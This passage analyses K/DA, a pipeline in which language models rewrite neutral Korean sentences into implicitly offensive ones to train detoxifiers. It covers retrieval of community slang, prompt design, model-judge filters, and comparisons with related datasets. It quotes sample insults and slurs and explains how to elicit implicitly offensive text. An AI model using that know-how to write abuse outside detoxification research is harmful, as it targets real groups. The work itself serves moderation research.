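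Retrieving the same number of comments from each site could help, but only once each site has enough comments on ordinary subjects. With K/DA's current store, the three nearest DC Inside comments to a sentence about home shopping would still mostly be about a politician. Collection first has to cover more pages on the smaller sites and limit how much comes from the largest one.

Saving the site and date with every comment would also let a developer rebalance the sites or give newer comments more weight without collecting everything again. These records would make it easier to delete a comment when its author objects, or to remove a batch that turns out to contain generated text.

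## Writing the offensive version with a language model

For each neutral sentence, K/DA's generation step gives a language model up to nine retrieved comments and three example rewrites. The model must return one sentence that keeps the neutral sentence's content but makes it offensive using the community's expressions. Models often refuse such requests.

In one mild pair from Jeon and colleagues, the original sentence tells a friend that he is now a middle-aged man, and the offensive version tells him that he is now an old fogey. The content is the same, but a single slang word makes the second one insulting.

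The model can also copy wording from the comments. For "Give me something clickbaity", two of the five versions repeat "trashy journalists" from a retrieved comment. One of them is "Hey, you trashy journalists, just spread more of your sensationalist stories." The insult suits the subject, but it adds a target, because the neutral sentence didn't mention journalists.

Jeon and colleagues found that when they gave the model more than three examples, it copied the examples' tone too closely and its output sounded like one or two communities. They don't give figures for this, so three is a rule of thumb for their set-up, not a general limit. The examples came from Reddit, with small changes, which makes copying a bigger problem in a Korean dataset. A developer could try drawing a different three from a larger pool for each request, so that no single set influences the whole dataset.

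### How much a model learns from one comment

K/DA relies on the model working out how to use an unfamiliar word from a comment or two. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested a harmless version of this skill in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 recent Korean words, dated each one, and asked 21 models to define them, given either the word alone or the word and one sentence that used it. They scored each model separately on words that appeared after its training data ended.

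On those newer words, the 13 proprietary models averaged 11.1% correct definitions from the word alone and 31.2% with one sentence. These are the scores for four of them:

| Model | Training data ends | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 19.5% | 41.5% |

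The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each model was tested on different words. Only 237 of the 4,271 words date from 2025 or 2026, so the scores for the two newest models are based on few words. Even so, one sentence helps all four models a lot, though three still fail to define more than half of the words.

To write the offensive version, a model needs to put a new word where a member of the community would put it, but it doesn't necessarily need to be able to define the word. When Kim and colleagues had models fill a gap in a sentence from four options, the proprietary ones picked the right new word 83.3% of the time. Choosing from a list is easier than writing, so K/DA's task is probably between the two tests in difficulty.

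Community slang is likely to be among the harder kinds of vocabulary for a model to define. The proprietary models defined 37% of institutional terms from the word alone, but only 27% of colloquial words. About half of the colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, which drop parts of the words they came from and so give the model fewer clues to their meaning.

This suggests an easy improvement to K/DA. It retrieves comments by topic, so nine comments may contain several new words but only one use of each. A second search could find more comments containing the same word. *KoAGE* tested only one sentence per word, so it is unclear how much a third or fourth would add, but either seems a better use of prompt space than another comment without slang.

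### Three ways the rewrite goes wrong

Jeon and colleagues describe three common failures. In one, the model replies to the neutral sentence instead of rewriting it. Given "All I can do is slap on a ton of moisturizer, ugh", the model wrote "Even Chanel cream wouldn't fix that ugly face." This is offensive and on topic, but it is what a hostile listener might say in reply. A detoxifier trained on the pair would learn to turn an insult about someone's face into a remark about the writer's own skin.

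Replies can also reverse an opinion. One example pair from K/DA's English version matches "I just had a pretty good meal at the olive garden" with the offensive reply "Wow, I can't believe you willingly subjected yourself to that microwaved slop." From this pair, a detoxifier would learn to rewrite a complaint about bad food as praise, which is worse than leaving the complaint alone.

The model can also change what the sentence is about, either because the retrieved comments are irrelevant or because it misunderstands the sentence or the slang. For example, a sentence wishing for an older or younger sister became a wish for "a prude or a gold digger". This error is hard to spot automatically because the two sentences are nearly identical apart from the slang, as in the home-shopping pair. But here the slang doesn't refer to the same people as the words it replaced. A program that compared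 only the wording would probably approve both pairs.

The model can also leave the sentence inoffensive. For example, it rewrote "You think being slim is too important" as "The idea that a slim body equals health can be dangerous", which is arguably more polite. Jeon and colleagues saw this often with factual statements and requests for information.

These sentences are difficult because they may contain nobody to insult. If the neutral sentence asks when a shop opens, the model can insult the shop's owner or the person it is asking, but either adds something that wasn't in the question. Pushing the model to be more offensive could therefore make it change the subject more often. It may be better to drop some of these sentences before generation but keep enough questions for the detoxifier to learn from, since people do ask questions rudely.

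Jeon and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurs. Separate counts would help a developer decide what to fix. Many replies would suggest a problem with the instructions or examples, while many changes of subject would suggest a problem with the retrieval.

### Which model writes the best versions

GPT-4 Turbo generated K/DA's main dataset. Jeon and colleagues gave the same retrieved comments and instructions to two smaller open models: Trillion-7B, which was trained from scratch with a focus on Korean, and Google's Gemma2-9B. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 500 pairs from each of the three models on the 1-to-5 scales. The last row shows GPT-4 Turbo's output before filtering.

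| Generator | Overall offensiveness | Implicit offensiveness | Pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.72 | 2.62 | 4.06 |
| Trillion-7B | 3.37 | 2.68 | 2.76 |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.01 | 2.29 | 3.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, unfiltered | 2.40 | 2.33 | 3.80 |

Trillion-7B's lead in implicit offensiveness is less than one standard error, so the two models are effectively tied on that measure. Trillion-7B's consistency is much lower, and its score of 2.76 is in the range the marking guide gives to sentences that only partly keep the context. Jeon and colleagues call the open models competitive with GPT-4 Turbo on both measures, which seems too generous to Trillion-7B.

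The paper's examples fit the scores. For a sentence meaning "My parents hate it", GPT-4 Turbo replaced "parents" with slang for overbearing older people. Trillion-7B left out that the parents hate it and compared them to people who collaborated with Japan. Gemma2-9B kept the sentence almost word for word and added swearing.

The comparison doesn't isolate writing ability, because each model also filtered its own output. A poor score could mean that a model writes badly or that it fails to reject its bad sentences. The unfiltered row helps separate the two. GPT-4 Turbo's raw candidates were far more consistent than Trillion-7B's filtered ones, so filtering can't be Trillion-7B's only problem. In implicit offensiveness, however, those raw candidates scored about the same as Gemma2-9B's filtered output, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Gemma2-9B on that measure may come mostly from better filtering.

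GPT-4 Turbo also has an advantage when it judges its own work, and it may not recognise Korean slang that Trillion-7B uses correctly. A useful next test would have Trillion-7B write the sentences, a stronger model filter them, and Korean community members score the results. If enough of the sentences passed the filter, Trillion-7B's low consistency would matter less.

All three models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. The closest work is *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, in which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models wrote toxic versions of ParaDetox's neutral sentences. The basic task is the same, but the sentences are in English, so the results can't show how well a model handles new Korean slang. The *KoAGE* scores give some reason to expect newer models to misuse fewer words, but they don't measure whether a model keeps the content of a sentence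 while making it offensive.

### Variety from speaker profiles

A developer can get variety by changing the imagined speaker as well as the number of comments in the prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaHate* to generate hate speech about 34 identity groups for training detectors. They took posts written between June 2016 and November 2019 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used GPT-4o to describe the kind of person who would write each one. After removing near-duplicates, they had 257,473 profiles, and they added 200,000 general-purpose profiles from an existing collection.

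They chose 2,285 of these by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the profile least like any already chosen:

$$\text{next profile} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Here S is the set chosen so far and e is a profile's embedding. The program finds each remaining profile's distance to its nearest neighbour in S and adds the profile with the largest distance to S. If three profiles are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from their nearest chosen neighbours, it adds the third. The selected profiles averaged 0.415 from their nearest neighbour, compared with 0.312 for a random selection.

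K/DA could use the same method to pick nine varied comments from the 50 nearest. This would reduce repetition, but some of the nine would be less relevant to the neutral sentence.

Eight models then wrote texts for every profile and identity group, expressing both positive and negative views. Of the 791,283 usable texts, six automated judges labelled only 13.9% hateful by vote, partly because half of the requests were for positive views.

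To measure variety, Zhang and colleagues averaged the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of pairs of GPT-4o mini outputs. The mean was 0.42 without profiles and 0.58 with them. This is a large increase, but it may not mean the insults were more varied. Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so a nurse's profile could increase the distance just because the output mentions hospitals.

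The profiles from 4chan produced less varied text than the general-purpose ones. Their outputs had a mean distance of 0.51, compared with 0.62, and contained 2,847 different words per 1,000 texts, compared with 3,412.

Other evidence on profiles is weaker. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models respond to 100 English creative-writing prompts. The texts scored higher when they repeated fewer words and phrases. Detailed profiles raised the score from 3.15 to 3.26 for the very large DeepSeek-V3 but barely changed it for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B (2.84 compared with 2.87). Short profiles, such as "a PR manager", worked about as well as detailed ones.

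Limiting the length of the response, with no profile, raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 3.32. Some of that gain may be an artefact, since Kambhatla and colleagues note that such scores depend on text length. Elaborate profiles still seem a low priority for K/DA, whose prompt already specifies a single sentence.

### Variety from several generators

There is better evidence for using several models. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 texts about five identity groups, generated either by one model or by eight. Using eight models raised the average F1 score on four test sets by 3.9 points (p = 0.004 over five training runs). Since the amount of data was the same, the gain came from the mixture of models or from the quality of the models added.

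The paper reports the underlying scores inconsistently. Its text gives an increase from 69.1 to 76.1, while its table gives 72.4 to 76.4. The table is probably more reliable, because it matches the 3.9-point gain apart from rounding.

The paper's figure of 10.2 points for covering more identity groups has a similar problem. It matches the difference between a set of 2,000 texts about one group and a set of 10,000 texts about all 34, so much of the gain could come from the extra data. When both sets had 10,000 texts from a single generator, going from five groups to 34 added only 2.3 points. On these numbers, adding generators helped more than adding groups.

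The experiment compares one generator with eight, so it doesn't show how many are enough. Even a generator that supplies few texts can add something. Claude 3 Haiku supplied only 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were the closest match for 5.8% of the sampled points across the combined range of outputs.

For K/DA, it would make sense to give the same comments to two or three models that preserve the content well. Adding a model like Trillion-7B would also increase variety, but the pipeline would need to discard more of that model's candidates.

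### Why profiles don't bring in new slang

The profiles in *PersonaHate* describe a speaker's attitudes and manner, and the prompt doesn't include the original posts. The generator's wording therefore has to come from its training data. Even if a profile did preserve some of the forum's vocabulary, those words would date from 2019 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the pipeline to newer subjects, including hostility over masks and vaccines, by asking for texts about them. But someone had to name each subject first, and the models' training data already covered these. A new word for an old target is a different problem, because nobody can ask for it by name until they know it exists.

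Slang invented by models isn't a good substitute for real slang. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a small Llama model have strong biases in the slang they generate, and that these differ from human usage. Kim and colleagues had model-run characters talk in simulated communities, and 32% of the words the characters coined were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words that people had coined for the same things. Plausible invented slang could take up space in a detoxifier's training data without improving the detoxifier.

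*PersonaHate* also doesn't produce neutral sentences to pair with its offensive ones. A developer could combine the approaches by adding a short speaker profile to K/DA's prompt. The retrieved comments would still supply the slang, and the neutral sentence would still determine the content.

### Using the language model only for neutral text

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a small Llama model to write only neutral sentences. Separate, much simpler neural networks generate the toxic texts, one network for each category of abuse in a labelled dataset. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell real posts in each category from generated ones.

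Training alternates between two goals. For a generated text g, the generator tries to reduce these two losses in turn:

$$L_{\text{toxicity}} = \max_{x \in B} \cos(g, x) \qquad L_{\text{authenticity}} = 1 - D(g)$$

B is a set of neutral sentences from the language model, and the cosine measures how similar two sentences' embeddings are. D(g) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that g is a real post in the intended category. The toxicity step makes the text less like its closest neutral sentence, and the authenticity step makes it more like real abusive posts. If the closest neutral sentence has a cosine of 0.7, the toxicity loss is 0.7, and the generator can reduce it by producing text less similar to that sentence.

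Li and colleagues tested the method on four English datasets by removing half of the training data and replacing it with generated text. A RoBERTa classifier's average F1 score on the hateful categories was 46.4 with no replacement, 48.4 with ToxiGAN's texts and 48.8 with the real data restored. The best method that had a language model write the toxic texts reached 47.9. ToxiGAN's score fell to 47.0 without the neutral sentences and the toxicity step, so these two parts account for most of its improvement.

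That is a respectable result for classification, but the method is poorly suited to making pairs. It rewards a text for being far from neutral sentences, and changing the subject can increase that distance but would ruin the pair. Li and colleagues defend ToxiGAN's barely grammatical sample output as closer to real online abuse, but it would be hard to match such a text to a neutral sentence.

ToxiGAN doesn't supply new slang either. Its generators learn their vocabulary from the labelled posts, and one of the four datasets dates from 2016. The neutral sentences don't help, because they contain no insults. New posts would add new words, but people would first have to label the posts by category. Retraining is a smaller obstacle. It took about 13 hours on one dataset, and the system could then write 16,000 texts in just over a minute.

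## Filtering for pairs that keep the same meaning

A detoxifier learns from its training pairs what to keep as well as what to remove. If the offensive half of a pair makes a claim that is missing from the neutral half, the pair trains the detoxifier to delete that claim. The detoxifier will then tend to delete similar claims from real comments.

Some toxic texts have no harmless version that keeps their meaning. In *DetoxLLM*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) trained on such texts anyway and expected their models to learn to change meanings too. They therefore added a second model that compares the input with the rewrite and warns the user if the meaning has changed. K/DA has no such warning, so it has to remove pairs that differ in meaning before training.

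Jeon and colleagues trained one detoxifier on translated CADD, which pairs each comment with a reply. In an example they report, the model rewrote "Filthy leftists who only care about money" as "Money is the best!!! We are rich people who love money!!!" This removed the insult but turned an attack on other people into a boast. Training on mismatched pairs would encourage this kind of mistake, though one output can't prove that they caused it.

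### What the judge has to decide

In K/DA, GPT-4 Turbo acts as the model judge for this filter. It receives a neutral sentence and five candidates and returns a label for each, without any reasoning. The prompt defines the possible labels and gives one example of each. Jeon and colleagues compared three versions:

- Context Shift has two classes. A candidate maintains the context if it means nearly the same as the neutral sentence and differs only in tone or toxicity. It shifts the context if it responds to the neutral sentence or criticises it.
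- QA and Paraphrasing has three classes: a paraphrase, an answer to the neutral sentence, or an "arbitrary relationship", which covers everything else.
- QA has only two classes, an answer or an arbitrary relationship.

The differences matter because a candidate can fail by replying to the neutral sentence or by changing its subject. Going by the definitions, the three versions should treat candidates like this:

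| Candidate | Context Shift | QA and Paraphrasing | QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, made offensive | Keep | Keep | No obvious class |
| Reply | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Different subject | No obvious class | Discard | Keep |

Context Shift also has a gap, since a sentence on a different subject neither keeps the meaning nor responds to anything. The judge seems to have handled this, as the printed examples of rejected pairs include one in which a wish for a sister became a wish for "a prude or a gold digger".

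### What each version kept

GPT-4 Turbo then scored 500 pairs from each filter's output on the 1-to-5 scales. The averages for the discarded candidates are not in the paper, but they follow from the other figures. If a filter keeps a share r of the candidates, then

$$\text{discarded average} = \frac{\text{unfiltered average} - r \times \text{kept average}}{1-r}$$

For Context Shift, this is (3.804 − 0.479 × 4.182) / 0.521 ≈ 3.46.

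| Filter | Retention rate | Consistency, kept | Consistency, discarded (calculated) | Implicit offensiveness, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.80 | – | 2.33 |
| Context Shift | 47.9% | 4.18 | 3.46 | 2.09 |
| QA and Paraphrasing | 64.2% | 3.85 | 3.72 | 2.33 |
| QA | 64.3% | 3.48 | 4.39 | 2.40 |
| Context Shift plus QA and Paraphrasing | 34.8% | 4.22 | 3.58 | 2.26 |

QA filtering made the data worse. The candidates it discarded averaged about 4.4 for consistency, and keeping those instead would have produced much better pairs. Jeon and colleagues explain that the judge had no suitable label for a good pair. Good pairs belonged under "arbitrary" by definition, but that word suggests two unrelated sentences, so the judge often labelled them as answers and the filter discarded them. Unrelated candidates fitted "arbitrary" well, so the filter kept them.

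Having a class for good pairs isn't enough, however. QA and Paraphrasing has one, but it improves on no filter by less than one standard error. This may be because its definition of a paraphrase requires only that the "overall context is similar", which is also true of most replies, whereas Context Shift requires nearly the same meaning.

Combining the two prompts gave no detectable gain over Context Shift alone. The combination would also need about 2,870 candidates to produce 1,000 pairs, compared with 2,090 for Context Shift alone. Jeon and colleagues chose Context Shift because the combination kept too few candidates, and that choice seems right.

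The combined figure also shows that GPT-4 Turbo is an unstable judge. If 34.8% of candidates passed both prompts, then 22.7% failed both, and the verdict changed on the other 42.5%, although the two prompts were differently worded versions of nearly the same question. The prompts therefore agreed on 57.5% of candidates, while two unrelated filters with the same retention rates would agree on 49.4% by chance.

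The consistency scores can't be used to tell which verdicts were right, because GPT-4 Turbo produced both. Human raters mostly agreed with the filter's choices, but a developer should still test several prompt wordings on a set of pairs labelled by people.

### Why the filter favours mild insults

Context Shift lowered average implicit offensiveness from 2.33 to 2.09, a drop of about three standard errors. By the same calculation as before, the discarded candidates averaged 2.55, so the filter tended to remove the implicitly offensive text that K/DA is meant to collect.

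This is probably because the easiest way to keep a sentence's meaning is to change very little. A candidate identical to the neutral sentence would pass the filter but be useless. Replies may also be easier to make offensive, since the person who wrote the neutral sentence is an obvious target.

K/DA relies on its next filter to remove the harmless candidates. Since each neutral sentence has five candidates, a developer could also keep only the most implicitly offensive of those that pass. This would reduce repetition, because the released dataset often pairs one neutral sentence with several nearly identical offensive ones.

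### How much an insult may add

An offensive version can't mean exactly the same as a neutral one, since it also has to express contempt. Under K/DA's scoring guide, extra words don't lower the consistency score if they contribute to the toxicity and the text keeps its overall meaning.

That rule is reasonable for swear words but too loose for many slurs. In one pair from Jeon and colleagues, the neutral sentence is "I guess women really like receiving flowers", and the offensive version replaces "women" with a slur for Korean women who are supposedly after men's money. The slur adds an accusation of greed and refers to a narrower group. A detoxifier trained on this pair learns to remove the accusation, which is probably what a moderator wants, but it also learns to turn a remark about some women into one about women in general.

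The judge's instructions encourage such additions. The Context Shift prompt's example of a good pair turns a remark that a man's wife earns good money into one implying that she earns it from adult content. This may explain why the filter accepted "Guys who act like obnoxious jerks still bother me" as a version of "But it still bothers me". A detoxifier trained on this pair would learn to remove the target of a complaint.

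K/DA's own detoxifier sometimes deletes too much. In one test comment, the commenter complained that an ex-girlfriend's constant messages were infuriating and asked whether she was an attention-seeking loser. The detoxifier rewrote this as "My ex-girlfriend keeps texting me." It was right to remove the insult, but it also removed the annoyance, which was the point of the comment and could have been kept.

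A better rule would allow added contempt but no new people, events or reasons. "That clown missed the bus" would be an acceptable rewrite of "He missed the bus", but "That clown missed the bus because he was drunk" would not. Slurs such as the one for women would remain borderline, because the same word expresses both the contempt and the claim.

Some detoxification work avoids the problem by leaving out implicit offence. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) notes that the 15-language PAN competition covered only explicit toxicity in texts with meaningful neutral content. Removing the swear words from such a text usually leaves the message intact, but an implicit insult may be most of the message. Results from explicit data therefore probably understate how hard it is to keep the meaning in K/DA.

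Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, later had three native speakers review all 7,555 pairs in K/DA's finished data. All three reviewers accepted 5,160 of the pairs (68%). This figure doesn't directly measure whether the pairs keep the same meaning, because none of the ten grounds for rejection was simply that the two halves had different meanings. The grounds included garbled text, personal information and neutral sentences that were already offensive.

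Some mismatched pairs therefore survived even this review. One neutral sentence means roughly "So hiking is something you go and do yourself." The offensive version means that people will find out if they go hiking, but it adds a warning that losers with no stamina could die on the mountain. A detoxifier trained on this pair would learn to remove that warning.

### The English version

Jeon and colleagues repeated the pipeline in English with translated prompts and neutral sentences from everyday conversations. It produced 539 pairs, and the 500 they scored averaged 2.56 for consistency, compared with 4.06 for the finished Korean data.

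At least two of the four printed examples have the same problem: they are replies, which Context Shift is supposed to reject. One is the insulting response to a good meal at a restaurant. Another is a mocking question that begins "Your friend met", in response to "My friend got to meet" a certain singer.

Jeon and colleagues say that machine-generated datasets generally preserve context less well than human-written ones. That can't explain the gap with Korean, because K/DA's Korean data is also machine-generated. They also say they did no prompt engineering for English, which is a more likely cause. Statements about someone's holiday or dinner may also invite replies more than the Korean sentences did.

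The unfiltered English candidates have no consistency score, so we can't tell how much worse they were to begin with. But a working filter should have caught the replies, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that the pipeline is language-agnostic. Trillion-7B's low consistency in Korean suggests that the prompts may not transfer reliably between models either. Anyone moving the filter to a new language or model should first check its decisions on about a hundred hand-labelled pairs.

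### Similarity thresholds

A filter that needs less compute would compare the embeddings of the two halves of each pair and discard pairs whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. This should remove candidates on a completely different subject, but it is badly suited to catching replies, because they are usually on the same subject and often repeat the same words.

One rejected K/DA candidate shows why. The neutral sentence is "We can spend up to 500,000 KRW a month", and the candidate is "500,000 KRW a month? Lol, sounds like your boyfriend's getting played." A very crude embedding could simply record which words each sentence contains. In translation, the sentences have 9 and 11 different words and share 4, so their cosine similarity is

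$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{9 \times 11}} \approx 0.40$$

The judge accepted the pair "Why are you sick right now?" and "Yo, are you on the shark week or something?", where "shark week" is slang for a period. The sentences have 6 and 9 words and share only 2, so their similarity is 2/√54 ≈ 0.27. Any threshold low enough to keep this pair also keeps the reply. Real embeddings capture meaning much better than word counts do, but shared subjects and unfamiliar slang can mislead them too.

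Choosing a threshold is also difficult. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) tested BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings. True paraphrases averaged 0.91 (standard deviation 0.05), but random pairs averaged 0.83 (standard deviation 0.03). If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.87 would reject about 21% of the paraphrases and accept about 9% of the random pairs. Replies would be harder to exclude than random sentences.

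A threshold may not work for another language either. In SynthDetoxM, the average similarity between the two texts in a pair was 0.79 in German and 0.68 in French. A threshold of 0.70 would keep the average German pair and reject the average French one. Filtering on similarity alone would also keep unchanged copies, which score a perfect 1, as Moskovskiy and colleagues point out.

Yuan and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no judgments of whether a rewrite kept the meaning against a threshold of 0.70, which they chose by looking at a sample. The two methods agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.55), and without human labels this doesn't show which one was wrong when they differed.

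Comparisons with human ratings are mixed. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automatic scores for detoxified texts matched people's ratings of content preservation. In English, the correlation was 0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.28 for cosine similarity. In Hindi, it was again 0.46 for GPT-4 but 0.59 for cosine similarity.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* provides more support for embeddings. In six of the nine languages it compared, an embedding-based score matched human ratings of content better than six general-purpose model judges did. But that score also measured similarity to a human-written rewrite, which K/DA doesn't have for its candidates. The raters may also have favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording, which would help any similarity score.

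These results are a good reason not to assume that a model judge is always better. But neither comparison included Korean, and both used the outputs of detoxification systems, which are designed to rewrite text rather than reply to it. K/DA's candidates probably include many more insulting replies, so a similarity score would do worse there.

### Entailment and trained classifiers

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences with the same meaning entail each other, so a program can test a pair in both directions. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) used a measure of this type, the Mutual Implication Score, for rewriting informal sentences as formal ones. In earlier tests on that task, the score's correlation with human judgments was between 0.62 and 0.77.

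This should catch the reply about the 500,000 won, because a monthly limit on the couple's spending doesn't imply that anyone's boyfriend is being fooled, or vice versa.

But the two-way test is too strict for offensive pairs. "That clown missed the bus" implies the neutral "He missed the bus," but not the reverse, so a good pair fails. Testing only whether the offensive version implies the neutral one would accept this pair, but it would also accept the version that says he was drunk. Entailment can be used to detect that a candidate has added something, but not whether the addition is contempt or new information.

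Entailment also applies poorly to questions and requests. "Give me something clickbaity" is neither true nor false, so it can't imply anything in the usual sense. The good correlations on making sentences formal may not carry over to insults, because making a sentence formal rarely adds a claim.

A classifier trained for this task could learn these distinctions. Khondaker and colleagues trained a small one to recognise whether a toxic text and its harmless version had the same meaning, and it outperformed general-purpose paraphrase detectors on such pairs. But ChatGPT supplied its training labels, so it may have learned ChatGPT's mistakes.

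Human labels are a safer basis for the filter. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human ratings of output from 14 detoxification systems. When tested on output from six other systems, the model's content scores were the best or close to the best in seven of the nine languages. For K/DA, people could label each Korean pair as good, a reply, off topic or containing an added claim. Separate labels would also show the generator's most common errors.

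None of these filters will work well if the model can't interpret the slang. K/DA gives the generator retrieved comments, but its filter prompt contains only the neutral sentence and the candidates. The prompt could easily include two or three comments that use the same slang word, which would probably help the filtering model as much as example sentences helped the models Kim and colleagues tested.

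## Filtering for the right kind of offensiveness

A candidate can keep the meaning of its neutral sentence and still be harmless, and the Context Shift filter tends to favour such candidates. K/DA therefore has a second filter, which Jeon and colleagues designed to reject candidates that are too mild or that rely on plain profanity.

Mild candidates have to be filtered out because they produce pairs of two neutral sentences. A detoxifier trained on many of these pairs would learn to reword comments that don't need changing. Explicit candidates would make good training pairs, but language models tend to write them anyway, and Jeon and colleagues wanted mostly implicit offence.

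In their own sample of community comments, explicit offence (22%) was about as common as implicit offence (23%). A detoxifier trained only on implicit examples would not be trained on the kind of offence that makes up about half of what it has to handle. Rejecting explicit candidates therefore makes most sense for a developer who can get explicit pairs elsewhere.

### Three filter prompts

Jeon and colleagues tried three prompts, all with GPT-4 Turbo as the model judge:

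- Derogatory Detection asks whether the candidate adds anything from a short list to the neutral sentence, such as disparagement of a group, slang that outsiders wouldn't understand, or respelled profanity. If it does, the filter keeps it.
- Tone Classification sorts candidates into implicit, negative and neutral, using general definitions, and keeps the implicit ones.
- Multi-meaning Relationship asks whether the candidate has several possible negative meanings. If so, the judge rates how negative it is from 0 to 5, and the filter keeps those between 2.5 and 4.

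The Derogatory Detection prompt's example is about Rummikub, a family tile game. The neutral sentence is "Haha, are you good at Rummikub?" The filter should keep "Haha, are you a total troll at Rummikub?", because "troll" is gaming slang for someone who spoils the game for others. It should reject "Haha, are you a Rummikub master?", which changes the wording but is a compliment.

These are the scores after each filter, with standard errors for implicit offensiveness:

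| Filter | Retention rate | Implicit offensiveness | Overall offensiveness | Pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory Detection | 63.2% | 2.62 ± 0.05 | 2.72 | 4.06 |
| Tone Classification | 18.6% | 2.17 ± 0.11 | 2.14 | 4.20 |
| Multi-meaning Relationship | 3.2% | 3.16 ± 0.26 | 2.13 | 4.21 |

Multi-meaning Relationship has the best implicit score, 3.16, but Jeon and colleagues rejected it because it kept so few candidates. The score is also uncertain because it probably comes from only the 16 or so sentences that passed, 3.2% of 500. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, is consistent with this. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, as in the Derogatory Detection row, a standard error of 0.26 implies a sample of about 18 sentences.

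That would also explain why the sentences seem to score a full point higher for implicit offensiveness than for overall offensiveness. The overall score has a standard error of only 0.058, so it probably covers all 500 sentences, including those the filter rejected. Multi-meaning Relationship's lead over Derogatory Detection is about two standard errors. The lead may well be real, but the sample is too small to show how large it is.

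Tone Classification is the worst choice. It discarded more than four-fifths of the candidates, and the ones it kept scored 2.17, within one standard error of the 2.09 that Context Shift's output scored before any filtering for offensiveness.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that giving the judge their expanded definition of implicit offensiveness was crucial. The comparison with Tone Classification supports this, but Multi-meaning Relationship scored highest without that definition. Derogatory Detection also had an advantage in the scoring because its list closely matches the checks on the scale for implicit offensiveness.

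### How many candidates the dataset needs

If the 63.2% applies to candidates that had already passed Context Shift, the share that survives both filters is

$$0.479 \times 0.632 \approx 0.303$$

K/DA's 7,555 finished pairs would then have needed about 24,900 candidates. With five candidates for each neutral sentence, that is about 5,000 neutral sentences.

The paper does not establish whether this reading is right, but the consistency scores support it. The outputs of all three filters score at least 4.06, compared with 3.80 for unfiltered candidates. Filtering for offensiveness would not obviously favor consistent pairs, so Context Shift had probably already run.

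If Jeon and colleagues instead measured the 63.2% on unfiltered candidates, the combined pass rate depends on how much the two filters overlap. It could be as high as 47.9%, if every candidate that passes Context Shift also passes Derogatory Detection, or as low as 47.9 + 63.2 − 100 = 11.1%. The dataset would then have needed between about 15,800 and 68,000 candidates.

On the first reading, Tone Classification would have needed about 85,000 candidates to produce the same number of pairs. Multi-meaning Relationship would have needed about 493,000, generated from nearly 100,000 neutral sentences. Generating that many may be affordable with a cheap model, but it is a lot for an improvement measured on about 16 sentences.

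The filter rejects all five candidates for some neutral sentences. If each candidate had an independent 30.3% chance of passing, this would happen to 0.697⁵, or about 16%, of the sentences. The true figure is probably higher, because some sentences are much harder to make offensive than others. GPT-4 Turbo had particular trouble with factual statements and requests for information, so the finished dataset probably has too few of these. A developer could count the passing candidates by sentence type and generate more for the types with too few.

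### What the filter removes in practice

The averages for the discarded candidates follow from the same calculation as for Context Shift, again on the first reading. For implicit offensiveness, the result is

$$\frac{2.092 - 0.632 \times 2.622}{0.368} \approx 1.18$$

The candidates that Derogatory Detection discarded had an average overall offensiveness score of about 1.24. The lowest possible score is 1, so nearly all of them were harmless. A sentence with plain profanity should score at least 4. At most about 8% of the discarded candidates could have scored that high, because a larger share would have raised the average above 1.24.

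Jeon and colleagues show three rejected candidates, all of them mild. One changes "I'm glad I don't wear a hat" to "I'm glad I don't wear a headscarf."

The prompt also does little to keep profanity out. Its rule about explicit curse words is the fourth on a list, and a candidate needs to satisfy only one item to pass, so a sentence that disparages women and also swears would pass. The printed English wording of the rule is muddled. Read literally, it counts the absence of a curse word against a sentence. The prompt's only example contrasts an insult with a compliment, which doesn't help the judge recognise a sentence that is too explicit.

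This did little harm in K/DA because GPT-4 Turbo rarely wrote plain profanity. Plain profanity scores only 1 for implicit offensiveness, so a dataset with a lot of it has a large gap between its average scores for overall and implicit offensiveness. K/DA's gap was 0.08 before Derogatory Detection and 0.10 after, compared with 2.08 for ParaDetox, which is mostly explicit.

Gemma2-9B's finished data has a gap of 0.73, even though Gemma filtered its own output with the same prompt. A developer with a cruder generator like this one needs another check. A list of well-known swear words would catch most plain profanity with almost no computation. It would miss respelled profanity, but K/DA is meant to keep that.

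### Do people agree with the filters?

Jeon and colleagues paid 15 native Korean speakers in their twenties and thirties, five of them AI researchers, to check GPT-4 Turbo's choices. For each filter, the raters saw 100 pairs of sentences and chose the one in each pair that better met the filter's criteria. On average, they made the same choice as GPT-4 Turbo 86% of the time for pair consistency and 90% for implicit offensiveness. The majority of the raters agreed with it in 97% and 94% of cases, respectively.

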